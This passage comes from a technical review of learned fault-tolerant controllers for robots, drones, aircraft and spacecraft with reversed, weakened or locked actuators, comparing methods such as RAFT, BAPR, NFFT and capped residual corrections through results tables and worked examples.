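| Best recurrent policy with an ordinary critic | Yes | No | 4.0% |
| No memory | Yes | Yes | 66.4% |
| RAFT (recurrent, the proposed method) | Yes | Yes | 70.2% |
| Recurrent, and receives the true faults | Yes | Yes | 82.4% |

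The second and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison, because they use the same type of recurrent policy and the same faults in training. Showing the faults to the critic raised success from 4.0% to 70.2%. The increase from 4.8% to 66.4% for policies without memory is less informative, because the policy that scored 4.8% also never trained on faults.

RAFT does not work mainly by inferring the fault. The policy without memory did almost as well, and when thrusters failed partway through a run, the success rates of both fell by about the same amount, to 61.0% and 64.7%. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez conclude that training had built a generally fault-tolerant response into the weights. This is possible because no thruster on the platform pushes backwards on command. The response still has limits, since with four dead thrusters RAFT succeeded in 52.2% of runs, compared with 80.1% for the policy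 that received the true faults.

The method would not give a memoryless policy the ability to handle an unknown reversal. For a given state and fault, the critic's prediction b does not depend on which command the policy picks, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. With π(u) as the probability of command u and ∇ as the change with respect to the policy's weights,

sum over u of π(u)·b·∇log π(u) = b·∇(sum over u of π(u)) = b·∇1 = 0

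A better-informed critic makes training less noisy but does not change the objective. If half of the machines are reversed, the best average command for a policy without memory is still zero. A recurrent policy could avoid this limit, and a critic given the sign might make it much easier to train. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez did not test reversals.

They also trained a version that estimated the faults from the last 32 observations, so that an operator could read the estimate. It succeeded about 11 percentage points less often than RAFT, and less often than a version with the same estimator left untrained (64.4%). As in the walking-robot study, a network trained to identify the physical fault did worse than one that could extract any information useful for control. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez suspect that a controller cannot identify a jammed-open thruster through passive observation and would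 need to issue test commands.

### Learning that continues in flight

Another approach is to let a pre-trained policy keep learning during flight. In *Hybrid Soft Actor-Critic and Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming Reinforcement Learning*, Teirlinck and van Kampen (2024) of Delft University of Technology first trained a policy offline in a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation II business jet, then added an online learner. The combined policy starts out identical to the offline one, so the aircraft never flies on random initial weights.

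The online learner estimates a local model of the aircraft at every step:

next change in state = F × last change in state + G × last change in command

Recursive least squares updates F and G from recent motion. G contains the effect of each control surface, as in the incremental controllers described earlier. The learner uses G to calculate how a change in the policy's weights would affect the tracking error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

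A reversal makes those adjustments harmful until the estimate G changes sign. On the one-step machine, the policy u = θ·x is ideal with θ = −1 while g is 1. After a reversal, the same policy doubles x at each step. To reduce the squared error, the learner changes θ in proportion to −(next x)·G·x. While G is still 1, this makes θ more negative, so the policy pushes harder in the wrong direction. Once G is −1, the same rule moves θ towards +1, the correct value. The speed of recovery therefore depends on how quickly least squares discards the old data.

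The combination's reported gains over the offline policy alone were modest. Tracking improved by 0.74% in normal flight, 5.46% under failures that affected pitch and 0.82% under failures that affected roll and yaw. A later version, described in *Safe & Intelligent Control* (Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen, 2025), used an offline algorithm that learns the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. The paper reports better control than earlier designs when ailerons and elevators are weakened. Neither abstract mentions a reversed control surface.

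In principle, this approach can respond to a fault that was not included in training, because the online part learns from the faulty aircraft. The other methods in this section keep their weights, or the rule that generates them, fixed after training.

### How much of the fault family training must cover

The policies that succeeded with reversed actuators had all been trained on both signs. The held-out tests in the Actuator Inversion Benchmark changed the mass, the pole length or the arm length, but never used a sign absent from training. Even so, DMA*-SH's score on non-overlapping tasks fell from 0.84 in training conditions to 0.73 outside the training range. As in the earlier example of a policy with memory, there is little reason to expect a policy trained only on healthy actuators to handle its first reversal after deployment.

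Training can easily cover both signs when a single factor flips every actuator together, as in the benchmark. If each actuator can reverse separately, four wheels have 16 combinations of signs and eight thrusters have 256. Training could include all of them, but the policy would need commands that move the actuators in different patterns to work out which ones had reversed.

The motion also has to contain evidence of the fault when the controller needs it. In the benchmark, the actuator's sign stayed the same throughout each run, and in training the history window started out full of steps with random commands, which are good test signals. A reversal during operation is harder to infer because, with a window of 128 steps, most of the data still come from the healthy actuator until 64 steps after the fault. The encoder of DMA*-SH also receives its sample of steps in random order, so it has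 no direct way to give the newest ones more weight. RMA keeps its history in order and was trained on conditions that changed mid-run, but the motors in its original study never reversed.

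## What if learning only identifies the fault and a formula corrects the command?

A policy such as DMA*-SH has to learn both which fault has occurred and how to change its commands in response. For a reversed actuator, a designer can instead write the correction as a formula that flips the command's sign, and train a network only to identify the fault. The network's output then determines whether the sign is flipped.

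### How BAPR identifies and undoes a reversal

*BAPR* applies this idea to simulated robots whose actuators reverse in one of four known patterns. A pattern is a list of signs, one per actuator. The method has five steps:

1. Reinforcement learning trains one policy for a single pattern, the reference. The policy's weights then stay fixed.
2. After each control step, five networks estimate the signal that the actuators must have received. Their input is the robot's state before and after the step, without the command.
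3. The program multiplies the last command by each of the four patterns and compares the results with the networks' estimate. A closer match is stronger evidence for that pattern.
4. A filter combines this evidence with its earlier belief. It allows for a small chance that the pattern has just changed, and older evidence loses half its weight about every 34 steps.
5. The controller multiplies the policy's next output by the inverse of the most probable pattern. A sign pattern is its own inverse, so this means flipping the same signs again.

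For example, a robot might have two actuators and a policy trained when both were healthy. The policy outputs (0.6, −0.3), but the first actuator has just reversed, so the robot receives (−0.6, −0.3). From the resulting motion, the networks might estimate that it received (−0.5, −0.35).

| Pattern | Signal it predicts | Squared distance from the estimate | Belief after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
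| (+, +) | (0.6, −0.3) | 1.21 | 0.2% |
| (−, +) | (−0.6, −0.3) | 0.01 | 89% |
| (+, −) | (0.6, 0.3) | 1.63 | Below 0.1% |
| (−, −) | (−0.6, 0.3) | 0.43 | 11% |

The beliefs in the table are calculated from equal starting probabilities, assuming normally distributed estimation errors with a variance of 0.1, about what the researchers measured on one of their robots. If the filter had assigned a 99% probability to (+, +) beforehand, this one step would still put (−, +) ahead, at 54%. Next, the policy outputs (0.5, 0.2). The formula changes this to (−0.5, 0.2), and the first actuator flips the sign of the first value back, so the robot receives (0.5, 0.2) as intended.

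If the controller has the right sign pattern, the correction is exact. This can be shown with two simulated robots that start in the same state and experience the same random noise, where one is healthy and the other has a fault with sign pattern G. The policy outputs the same command q for both. The faulty robot's controller sends G·q, and the fault turns this into G·(G·q) = q, because each sign multiplied by itself is 1. Both robots therefore move to the same next state. The same holds at every later step, so the two trajectories stay identical, even if the pattern changes along the way.

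### Results on a running robot

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with six motors, rewarded mainly for moving forwards. In the main experiment, each of the four patterns reversed three motors, and the pattern changed every 250 steps of a 1,000-step run. The researchers trained each method ten times with different random seeds. All the trained controllers in the table received 8.4 million steps of experience.

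| Controller | Return, changing pattern | Return, constant pattern |
|---|---|---|
| BAPR's policy, given the true pattern | 3422.0 | 3432.5 |
| BAPR | 3297.1 | 3403.5 |
| RE-SAC ablation (a robust method with its regularization switched off) | 2360.2 | 2435.9 |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method without memory | 2287.1 | 2382.6 |
| Recurrent ESCP, which infers conditions from 16 steps of history | 2046.0 | 2117.0 |
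| BAPR's policy, uncorrected | 340.3 | 560.3 |

The last row shows how much performance depends on the correction. With a constant pattern, the uncorrected policy earns about 3,430 on its own reference pattern, so its average on the other three must be about −400.

BAPR identified the correct pattern 98.55% of the time, with a median delay of three steps after a change. The first command after a change is almost certain to be wrong, because the controller detects the change from that command's effect. Over the first eight steps, it used a wrong pattern 46.8% of the time. HalfCheetah runs don't end when the robot falls, so a few wrong commands do little harm. On the reversed spacecraft with stiff PD gains, however, the error would more than double in three control steps of 0.02 seconds each.

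SAC scored surprisingly well for a policy that cannot detect a reversal. The four patterns form two pairs of exact opposites, yet SAC earned two-thirds of what BAPR's policy earned with the true pattern. Some ways of running must therefore work reasonably well even with every command negated, so lacking memory limits a policy less here than in tasks such as reaching a target.

BAPR failed the composite success criterion registered before training. It had to beat each competitor on at least 8 of the 10 seeds and in at least 24 of the 30 combinations of seed and test sequence. Against SAC, it won on 7 seeds and in 23 combinations. When given the true pattern, BAPR's policy also had to beat SAC by at least 10% on 8 seeds, and it did so on 7. BAPR still outscored SAC by an average of 1,010 points (95% confidence interval 392 to 1,628). On the three seeds that BAPR lost, its policy was at best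 4.1% better than SAC even with the true pattern, so most of the shortfall came from the policy rather than the estimator. In a later comparison with five new seeds and matching software versions, BAPR won on all five, averaging 3,611.7 against 2,005.5 for SAC.

The comparison also gave BAPR extra information. Its estimator trained on 178,000 steps labelled with the true pattern, and other policies had to be trained first to generate those steps. The 8.4 million excludes both the labelled steps and the training of those other policies. The return also depends on how the estimator is trained. When three estimators trained with a different recipe were used with nine of the original policies, the return was between 2,703 and 2,773, compared with 3,298 when the same policies were given the true pattern.

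A correction can at best restore the performance the policy had before the fault. On a simulated swimming robot, BAPR's policy scored lower than SAC even when given the true pattern (50.3 against 55.0), so the researchers did not train an estimator for that robot. On Hopper and Walker2d, two robots that have to balance, every tested run ended before the first scheduled pattern change.

### The same estimate, used in two ways

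A separate experiment on Reacher, a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target, is a better test of the formula itself. It compared BAPR with a SAC policy that received the estimator's beliefs as extra inputs and had to learn how to use them. Both methods used the same frozen estimator and had equal training experience. Returns on this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Average return over five seeds |
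|---|---|
| BAPR's policy, given the true pattern | −4.5 |
| BAPR: beliefs choose the sign correction | −6.8 |
| SAC with the beliefs as inputs | −14.4 |
| SAC without memory or beliefs | −27.1 |

BAPR beat the policy that took the beliefs as inputs on all five seeds. When the faults also swapped the two channels, BAPR again did better on every seed (−6.4 against −11.1). The formula therefore gave a benefit beyond the information in the estimate. Part of this advantage may come from easier training, since BAPR's policy had to learn only one pattern, while the other policy had to learn all four from the same amount of experience. A similar comparison on HalfCheetah was inconclusive.

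Better identification did not always improve control. On Reacher, identification accuracy was 81% with the filter and 51% using only the latest step, but the return was no better. Misidentifying an actuator's sign changes the signal it receives by twice the size of the intended command. Mistakes therefore have almost no effect when commands are small, which is also when the motion provides the least evidence about the sign.

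BAPR's main controller is a trained network, and only the correction is analytic. Its results support separating identification from control, but they don't show how a physical control law would perform with a learned estimate.

### Physical control laws with learned estimates

In *Learning-based Minimally-Sensed Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Flight Control*, O'Connell, Cho and colleagues tested a combination of this kind on a real 9.4-kilogram drone with eight rotors at Caltech. A conventional feedback controller flies the drone, an allocation matrix divides the required thrust and torques among the motors, and software called Neural-Fly for Fault Tolerance (NFFT) updates that matrix after a fault. Caltech's *Virtual Sensors Help Aerial Vehicles Stay Aloft When Rotors Fail* calls the result virtual sensors, because the software infers that a motor has failed from the aircraft's movement. Physical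 sensors for every possible fault in every rotor would add cost and weight, and could fail themselves.

The fault estimate itself comes from regression. NFFT looks for the effectiveness η of each motor, between 0 and 1, that minimises

weighted sum of (measured force − predicted force)² + γ × (sum over motors of |η − 1|)

The first term gives recent measurements more weight. The second term, whose strength is γ, favours explanations in which most motors are healthy. This helps because eight motors produce only one total thrust and three torques, so many combinations of partial losses could produce the same motion at any one moment.

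The neural network predicts aerodynamic forces such as drag, which would otherwise appear in the regression as lost thrust. Without the network, the estimates were reasonable in a hover but became unreliable in forward flight. The network was trained on ten minutes of manual flight with no motor failures. During later flights, the software adjusts only the weights that combine the network's outputs.

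O'Connell and colleagues switched off motors while the drone flew at 7.5 metres per second. NFFT reached a new allocation in 0.66 seconds and reduced the average position error by 48% compared with the standard controller. Using the learned forces without the fault estimate increased that error by 74%, because the network modelled the effects of a dead motor as aerodynamic forces. When an outer motor failed, the peak yaw error averaged 12.9 degrees with the standard controller, 7.0 with NFFT and 1.9 with a version that sensed the failure directly. The averages cover only four failures per controller, but the lower error with direct sensing suggests that much of NFFT's remaining error came from the delay in identifying the fault.

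A learned estimate can also help with a known actuator loss. In *MPC for underactuated spacecraft control with a Lyapunov supervised physics-informed neural network*, Ayanmanesh Motlaghmofrad, Cena and colleagues (2026) simulated a satellite whose reaction wheels cannot turn it directly about one axis. The MPC accounts for this limitation from the start but uses slightly wrong inertia values. A network estimates the disturbance torque that would explain the difference between the predicted and actual motion.

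During training, a physical model uses the network's torque estimate to predict the turning rate ten short steps ahead, and training minimises the squared error in that prediction. In operation, the controller uses the estimate to correct the wheel command, and a stability check scales the correction down if it might increase an energy-like measure of the error. If the check rejects the correction completely, the MPC alone controls the satellite.

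All three versions flew from the same 100 starting attitudes:

| Controller | Average final error | Largest final error |
|---|---|---|
| MPC alone | 0.087° | 0.49° |
| MPC and network | 0.072° | 0.16° |
| MPC, network and stability check | 0.076° | 0.23° |

The improvement is modest on average but substantial in the worst case. The check reduced this improvement somewhat because it tests each correction with the same slightly wrong inertia that the network is meant to correct. Even so, the network did better than the one Lacedonio trained to replace the MPC on another satellite with too few wheels. The two networks had hidden layers of the same size, but the satellites and the training differed, so this network's smaller role is only one possible reason it did better.

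### When a formula finds the fault and a learned policy responds

Faults can also be identified without learning. In *Active Fault Tolerant Flight Control System Design*, Khan, Williams and colleagues (2016) used a Kalman filter to identify a failed engine in simulation within seconds, then updated a model predictive controller. Other designs combine an analytic estimate with a learned controller, as Kumar, Ibrahim and colleagues did in *Real-Time Learning Based Planning for Autonomous Rendezvous in Space* for a simulated spacecraft that starts 100 metres from a satellite and has two hours to reach a point 5 metres from it.

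A network learns to imitate an MPC that would need too much computation to run on board. If the spacecraft strays too far from its planned path, a regression compares the commands with the measured motion to estimate how the thrusters' effect has changed. A second regression then adjusts the last layer of the network.

This last layer is a three-by-three matrix that multiplies the network's output, so the adaptation resembles the correction in BAPR. In the tests, the thrusters kept 70%, 60% and 80% of their strength along the three axes. A matrix with 1/0.7, 1/0.6 and 1/0.8 (about 1.43, 1.67 and 1.25) on its diagonal would cancel the loss exactly. Averaged over 100 trials, the final position errors were:

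| Condition | Final error |
|---|---|
| No fault | 1.33 m |
| Fault from the start, no adaptation | 24.79 m |
| Fault from the start, with adaptation | 3.05 m |
| Fault after 1,000 seconds, with adaptation | 4.29 m |

The learned policy performed poorly under the fault until regression supplied the missing information, and then came close to its normal performance. This suggests that what a controller can infer about a fault may matter more than whether the controller is learned. However, the test was fairly easy, because the thrusters never reversed and the same losses applied throughout. Kumar, Ibrahim and colleagues leave a wider variety of faults and disturbances to future work.

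*Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (Wafi, 2026) uses a similar division for a simulated quadcopter, with an observer derived from equations and a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The observer's estimate converges if the fault is constant and there are no disturbances, and its error stays bounded if the fault changes slowly. A reversal may not meet these conditions, because as a signal added to the command it equals −2 times the command and so changes as fast as the command does.

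### Faults outside the list

BAPR's filter divides all of its probability among the patterns on its list, even if none of them is right. The HalfCheetah list, for example, does not include a healthy robot. Each listed pattern reverses three of the six motors, so if all six worked normally, any choice would leave three of them with the wrong sign. The designer could list all 64 sign patterns, but the filter would then have more possibilities to rule out. The designer could also check how well the best pattern fits, because a large mismatch would mean the fault is probably not on the list.

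In *ActionShift*, Attri tested a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube while hidden settings changed the meaning of its commands. The settings could reverse, rescale or swap command channels, among other changes. The arm's policy succeeded every time when it was given the settings and never without them. A program that tested the arm and compared its responses with a short list of nine candidate settings, including the correct one, restored the success rate to 98.7%.

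Success dropped to 45.8% when the program was given only the possible kinds of change instead of the nine candidates. Adding evidence from the gripper's finger positions later raised it to 71.5%. Networks trained to infer the settings from ordinary motion did not restore control at all, and their predictions of the signs were no better than chance. Part of BAPR's accuracy must therefore come from having only four patterns to choose from.

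NFFT can represent any combination of weak and dead motors, but not an effectiveness below 0. The best it could do with a reversed motor is to treat it as dead, and that estimate would remain wrong for as long as the motor kept receiving commands.

### Faults that the motion does not reveal

If two patterns differ only in the sign of the second actuator, and the controller sends that actuator only zeros, the robot moves identically under both. No estimator can tell them apart, and if both are equally likely, any guess is right half the time. *BAPR* proves this for any set of patterns whose transformed commands are identical. Non-zero commands do not help if their effects are too small to measure.

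An actuator can therefore fail while it is idle, and the controller won't detect the fault until it next uses that actuator. O'Connell and colleagues dealt with a similar problem after a motor failure. A perfect correction would stop using the dead motor, but the software would then receive no further evidence about it, so they kept sending the motor its normal share of the commands to keep the fault detectable.

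Deliberate test commands can fill the gap, and they need not take long if they are chosen well. In Attri's experiments, one program chose its tests to suit the task and stopped once the remaining uncertainty no longer affected the commands. It needed 2.9 test steps on average and succeeded about as often as a program that always used six.

### Corrections that the actuator cannot deliver

Correcting a reversed sign doesn't make a command larger, but compensating for lost strength does, and the larger command may exceed the actuator's limit. Suppose an actuator accepts commands between −1 and 1 and its gain has fallen to 0.5. To get the effect of a normal command of 0.8, the controller would have to send 1.6. The actuator accepts at most 1, so it delivers 0.5. The faulty machine can follow the healthy one exactly as long as the required effect is no larger than 0.5. Beyond that, its trajectory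 differs however accurate the fault estimate is.

The limit can also change the direction of a combined command. Suppose the intended effect on two axes is (0.8, 0.2), but the first actuator is at half strength and can produce at most 0.5. The result is (0.5, 0.2), about 8 degrees off the intended direction. Scaling both parts down to (0.5, 0.125) would preserve the direction but produce less force.

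When the gain is zero, no correction exists. The formula for the ideal correction in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh, 2025) requires an inverse, so the paper assumes that every reaction wheel on its simulated spacecraft keeps some effectiveness. But a gain slightly above zero is of little practical use, because at a gain of 0.05, even an effect of 0.1 would require a command of 2.

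A controller that can do more than apply a fixed multiplication can work around some of these limits. NFFT solves an optimisation problem that shifts more of the load to the working motors while keeping every motor within its range. An MPC that receives the estimated gain can plan a slower manoeuvre that never requires more than the weak actuator can deliver.

Delays are harder to undo, because no formula can send a command before the controller has computed it. In Attri's cube-picking task, a delay of two to four steps reduced the success rate to 2.7%, even when the program had all the correct settings. A new policy that was also given these settings, along with its own last four commands, and was trained with delays succeeded in 52.8% of runs.

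## What if learning only adds a small correction to an existing controller?

BAPR's estimator has a narrow role but full authority over the command. Designers can instead limit the learned part's authority with a capped residual correction, which is a learned term of bounded size added to an existing base controller's command. The base controller can be a formula or a trained policy with frozen weights.

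In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), Johannink, Bahl and colleagues added a learned correction to a hand-designed controller because a policy that learns from scratch needs a lot of data and tries commands that may be unsafe on a real machine. Their robot arm had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. When the standing blocks were misaligned, the hand-designed controller succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts. Adding a correction learned in under three hours raised this to 15 of 20. Their design does not limit the size of the correction.

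### Why designers cap the correction

A cap on the correction limits the harm that the learned part can do. Suppose the spacecraft with the stiff PD gains, 22.5 and 12, is at rest on its target with a healthy wheel, and the correction is capped at 0.1 newton-metres in either direction. Because this loop does not overshoot, the worst sequence of corrections the network can output is a constant 0.1. The craft then settles where the Kp term cancels the correction, 0.1/22.5 = 0.0044 radians (a quarter of a degree) from the target, and no bug or unfamiliar input can make the network push it further.

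A cap can also be a percentage of the base command. With a 20% cap, the total command is always between 80% and 120% of the base command. The circle criterion, a standard stability test, confirms that with these PD gains the healthy spacecraft settles no matter how the network varies the correction within that range. But the network cannot add any correction when the base command is zero.

Both bounds depend on a base controller that pulls the machine back toward its target. A constant torque of 0.1 newton-metres would make the spacecraft spin faster and faster if nothing opposed it.

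Capping the correction can also reduce performance. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) describes an earlier attempt to preserve a base controller's guarantees by allowing only a simple linear correction, and notes that this greatly limits how well the combined controller can perform.

### What a 20% correction can repair

To cancel a gain of g, the controller must send u/g instead of the normal command u, so the correction must supply (1/g − 1)·u. The last column below gives the gain closest to normal that a 20% correction can achieve.

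| Gain g | Correction needed | Best effective gain with a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +11% | 1 |
| 0.83 | +20% | 1 |
| 0.5 | +100% | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | +300% | 0.3 |
| 0 | None works | 0 |
| −0.5 | −300% | −0.4 |
| −1 | −200% | −0.8 |

A correction capped at c can restore full strength as long as the actuator's gain is at least 1/(1 + c), which is 0.83 for a 20% cap and 0.5 for a 100% cap.

An actuator below that limit may still be good enough. At a gain of 0.5, the PD-controlled spacecraft reaches its target even without the learned correction, which only gets it there faster. It succeeds because the PD formula keeps commanding torque as long as an error remains.

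With a reversed wheel, the same continued pushing makes the error grow. With the gentler PD gains of 1 and 2, the error doubles about every 0.29 seconds, and the best possible 20% correction lengthens the doubling time to 0.35 seconds. The correction can change the direction of the push only if it is larger than the base command.

A correction capped at 0.1 newton-metres can fully undo a reversal only close to the target, where base commands are small. With the stiff gains, it can do so for a craft at rest up to 0.13 degrees off target. At a quarter of a degree, it can only cancel the wrong push. A bad correction could also move the healthy craft by up to a quarter of a degree, so raising the cap increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm.

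### A quadrotor with one weak motor

*Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned correction to a PID controller tuned for a healthy drone, and caps the correction at 20% of the nominal command. The correction comes from a policy trained in the style of RMA. Its adaptation module infers the drone's condition from one second of states and commands, using a transformer, a network that can relate any moment in its input to any other.

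In the simulated faults, one motor turned at 80% to 90% of the commanded speed. Thrust varies with the square of the speed, so the worst fault removed 36% of that motor's thrust. Kim and colleagues' motor commands are speeds, so a correction capped at 20% can fully compensate for a motor that turns at 83% or more of the commanded speed, which is a thrust loss of up to about 31%. The correction can fully compensate for about two-thirds of the fault range and partly compensate for the rest.

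The drone had to hover within 17 centimetres of a target for at least one second. Kim and colleagues ran 100 trials on the simulated drone used in training and on two others, one 50% heavier and one 30% lighter.

| Controller | Training drone | Heavier drone | Lighter drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID alone | 53% | 55% | 45% |
| PID plus correction, convolutional module | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| PID plus correction, transformer module | 95% | 91% | 96% |
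| PID alone, no fault | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the training drone, the transformer version had an average (root-mean-square) position error of 0.13 metres, compared with 1.22 for PID alone and 0.06 without a fault. PID alone did not reliably compensate for the fault, even though no motor lost more than 36% of its thrust. A single weak motor unbalances the drone as well as reducing its lift, and in one example the drone with PID alone crashed after about seven seconds.

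The two versions with a correction used the same kind of controller and differed in how they inferred the condition. The convolutional module's code was about 50 times further from the correct code than the transformer's, yet its success rate was only 6 to 9 percentage points lower. Much of the improvement over PID may therefore come from a correction that suits every fault in this narrow range rather than from accurate fault inference. A version with no adaptation module would have tested this. The study covered only simulated hovering and left out dead and reversed motors.

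### Corrections that adapt during the fault

The correction in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* starts learning only after deployment. The base controller is a SAC policy that was trained on a healthy simulated robot and then frozen. The program records how the joints move when the healthy robot runs. After a fault, it compares the joint motion with this record and adjusts the correction to reduce the difference. It clips each output of the correction at 0.15 and raises the correction's influence only when the reward stays low.

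The table gives average returns after a moderate loss of actuator strength. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, the fault affected only the hips, knees and ankles, because weakening every joint made the robot collapse almost immediately, with or without the correction.

| Controller | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 3612 | 8168 |
| Policy trained on random faults | 3093 | 11620 |
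| Policy that receives an inferred fault, trained on faults | 7548 | 5754 |
| Frozen policy plus a simple online correction | 4000 | 8703 |
| Frozen policy plus the cerebellar correction | 7239 | 13981 |

On HalfCheetah, the correction doubled the frozen policy's return even though training included no faults. On Humanoid, its lead over the policy trained on random faults was small compared with the variation between runs. Under some of the most severe Humanoid faults, the robot did worse with the correction than without it.

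This design would reject the correction needed to undo a reversal. Its "directional consistency gate" suppresses any correction that opposes the base command. To check for this, the program multiplies the correction by the base command joint by joint and adds up the products; a negative sum means they oppose each other. If joint j is reversed and its base command is a, the correction for that joint has to be −2a, which adds −2a² to the sum, a negative amount whenever a is nonzero.

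The gate has a good reason to exist, as a follow-up by the same group found. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, took a simulated four-legged robot with a frozen policy, more than doubled the ground friction mid-run, and measured how long the robot took to regain half of the lost reward:

- With an unrestricted correction, it did not recover within 4,500 steps, and neither did the robot without a correction.
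- A cap brought the average down to 3,834 steps.
- Adding a rule that weakens corrections opposing the base command brought it down to 448.
- Also varying the correction's overall strength with performance brought it down to 409.
- Also strengthening the correction at joints with persistent errors brought it down to 189.

Giving the unrestricted correction four times as many features did not help. These results support capping the correction, but they come from a change in friction rather than an actuator fault.

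When the actuators dropped to 76% of their strength, the full method took 3,962 steps and eventually reached 67% of the normal reward, compared with 43% for the frozen policy. RMA and PEARL, which both train on varied conditions and infer the present one, reached 64% and 91%, respectively. On a real robot arm with weakened actuation, the correction cut the average recovery time from 498 to 401 steps, but individual trials varied by about 200 steps, so the size of the gain is uncertain with only ten trials.

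The method assumes that the base policy still stabilises the robot after the change. In the tests, the robot failed under the same extreme actuator fault with and without the correction. Jayasinghe and colleagues conclude that the correction speeds up recovery without extending the range of faults the robot can survive.

### A small correction to a large robot policy

A vision-language-action policy is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. In *CAPABLE*, Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues (2026) froze one such policy, OpenVLA-OFT, and trained a correction for arms with a locked joint. Six numbers, each between −1 and 1, command the hand's motion, and the correction can change each by at most 0.1.

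Such a small correction can matter because it adds up. Over 50 steps, a correction at its limit shifts the command by as much as five full-size steps. The arm also has seven joints for six directions of hand motion, so the other joints can often make up for a locked one.

CAPABLE compares what each joint was supposed to do with what it did over the last 16 steps. The same small network reads the history of every joint, so it can apply what it learned about one locked joint to another. CAPABLE then uses the arm's geometry to work out which hand motions are still possible. It trains this estimate without fault labels by comparing its prediction of the next motion with the actual one.

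Khoshnazar and colleagues locked four of the joints in training, one at a time. They then tested 28 simulated tasks, including some with a locked joint that had never failed in training.

| Controller | Healthy arm | Joints that failed in training | New joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 91.4% | 41.6% | 24.8% |
| Frozen policy plus a formula that shifts motion to working joints | 81.6% | 61.3% | 32.9% |
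| Capped correction without history | 90.6% | 68.4% | 39.4% |
| Capped correction, one network for the whole arm's history | 88.1% | 73.8% | 41.9% |
| CAPABLE | 90.8% | 86.7% | 59.3% |
| DEFT, which receives the true fault and task state | 89.7% | 70.1% | 62.8% |

The three capped corrections have the same authority and differ mainly in how they use information about the fault. On the new joint, CAPABLE succeeded 20 percentage points more often than the version without history. This is some of the clearest evidence in these studies that fault information matters separately from the size of the correction. The network's structure also matters. The version with one network for the whole arm had the same history as CAPABLE, but on the new joint it did little better than the version without history.

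CAPABLE had no advantage over the whole-arm version when the new joint kept only part of its strength. It scored 62.3%, the whole-arm version 64.1% and the frozen policy 44.2%. On a real arm with joints locked in software, CAPABLE succeeded in 24 of 30 trials and the whole-arm version in 13. Khoshnazar and colleagues did not test a reversal. If the hand-motion commands themselves were reversed, a command of 0.5 would need a correction of −1, ten times the cap.

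### Why blending two controllers does not help with a reversal

Instead of adding a correction, a designer can average two complete commands. Tatari (2026), in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, blended the steering angles from a learned SAC policy and an MPC for a simulated car:

steering = 0.92 × SAC command + 0.08 × MPC command

The blend's average (root-mean-square) distance from the path was 1.7 centimetres, the same as for SAC alone and better than MPC's 2.8. Reducing the tyres' cornering stiffness by 20%, which weakens the effect of steering, hardly changed this.

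Tatari then ran five separately trained policies from 25 starting positions each. SAC and the blend lost control in the same 3 of the 125 runs, while PID and MPC never did. In the failed runs, the learned policy steered the wrong way at its limit of 0.4 radians. The blend gives the learned policy most of the authority and in effect caps the MPC, whose share of the command can be at most about 0.031 radians. Even if the MPC steers fully the opposite way, the command is still 0.34 radians in the wrong direction.

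Tatari proposes giving the MPC more weight when the car leaves familiar conditions. This could have prevented the three failures, because the MPC was steering correctly, but it would not help if the steering were reversed. Both controllers were built on the same vehicle model, in which a positive steering angle always turns the car the same way. Suppose the car is left of its path, and the two controllers command 0.10 and 0.06 radians to the right. Any weighted average of these commands is also to the right, so the reversed steering turns the car left, away from the path. Changing the weights only changes how sharply it turns. Comparing the two commands would not reveal the fault either, because both are to the right.

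### Adapting one layer of a network

Taheri and colleagues also assume a known sign, and their proof depends on it. Their base controller is a physics formula for a spacecraft with four reaction wheels. They trained a six-layer network on simulated weak wheels to supply the missing torque. In flight, the software updates only one layer, which takes less computation than updating all six. To choose the layer, they made small random changes to each layer's weights in simulation, measured the effect on tracking error, and selected the fourth.

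In the test, one wheel lost 50% of its strength for 15 seconds and another lost 75% for 30 seconds. Updating the fourth layer gave a smaller error than updating the first layer, the fifth layer or no layer. Adding a separate fault estimate helped when the estimate was close (40% for a true loss of 50%) but hurt when it was far off (45% for a true loss of 75%).

Taheri and colleagues prove that the tracking error shrinks to within a fixed bound if every wheel's gain, g, stays above 0 and no higher than 1. A simpler correction shows why zero is a natural limit. Suppose the controller measures the missing torque at each step and adds it to the base command at the next. If the total command is u, the missing torque is (1 − g)·u.

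- With a base command of 1 and a gain of 0.5, the corrections are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching the required value of 1.
- With a gain of −1, they are 2, 6, 14 and so on, while the required value is −2.

Each round multiplies the remaining error in the correction by 1 − g, so the method works only for gains between 0 and 2, the same limits as incremental control with an assumed gain of 1. After a reversal, it responds to the missing torque by commanding more. A 20% cap would stop the correction from growing further, but the reversed wheel would then push 20% harder in the wrong direction. So with the gentler PD gains, the spacecraft's error would double every 0.25 seconds instead of every 0.29.

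### Does a hybrid inherit the errors of its model?

In *Adaptive Compensation for Robotic Joint Failures Using Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Pham, Aikins and colleagues (2024) object that a hybrid depends on the accuracy of its model-based controller. They argue that the learned part may struggle to compensate if the controller's model is wrong or too simple.

The researchers trained an end-to-end policy to open a drawer with a simulated arm. It succeeded in 98% of runs with a healthy arm, 96% with a permanently broken joint and 82% when the joint worked only in the second half of the run. For comparison, they calculated the path an arm would follow under a standard geometric method with one joint fixed, and it missed the drawer. These results support their policy, but they did not test a hybrid, so their claim about hybrids remains unsupported.

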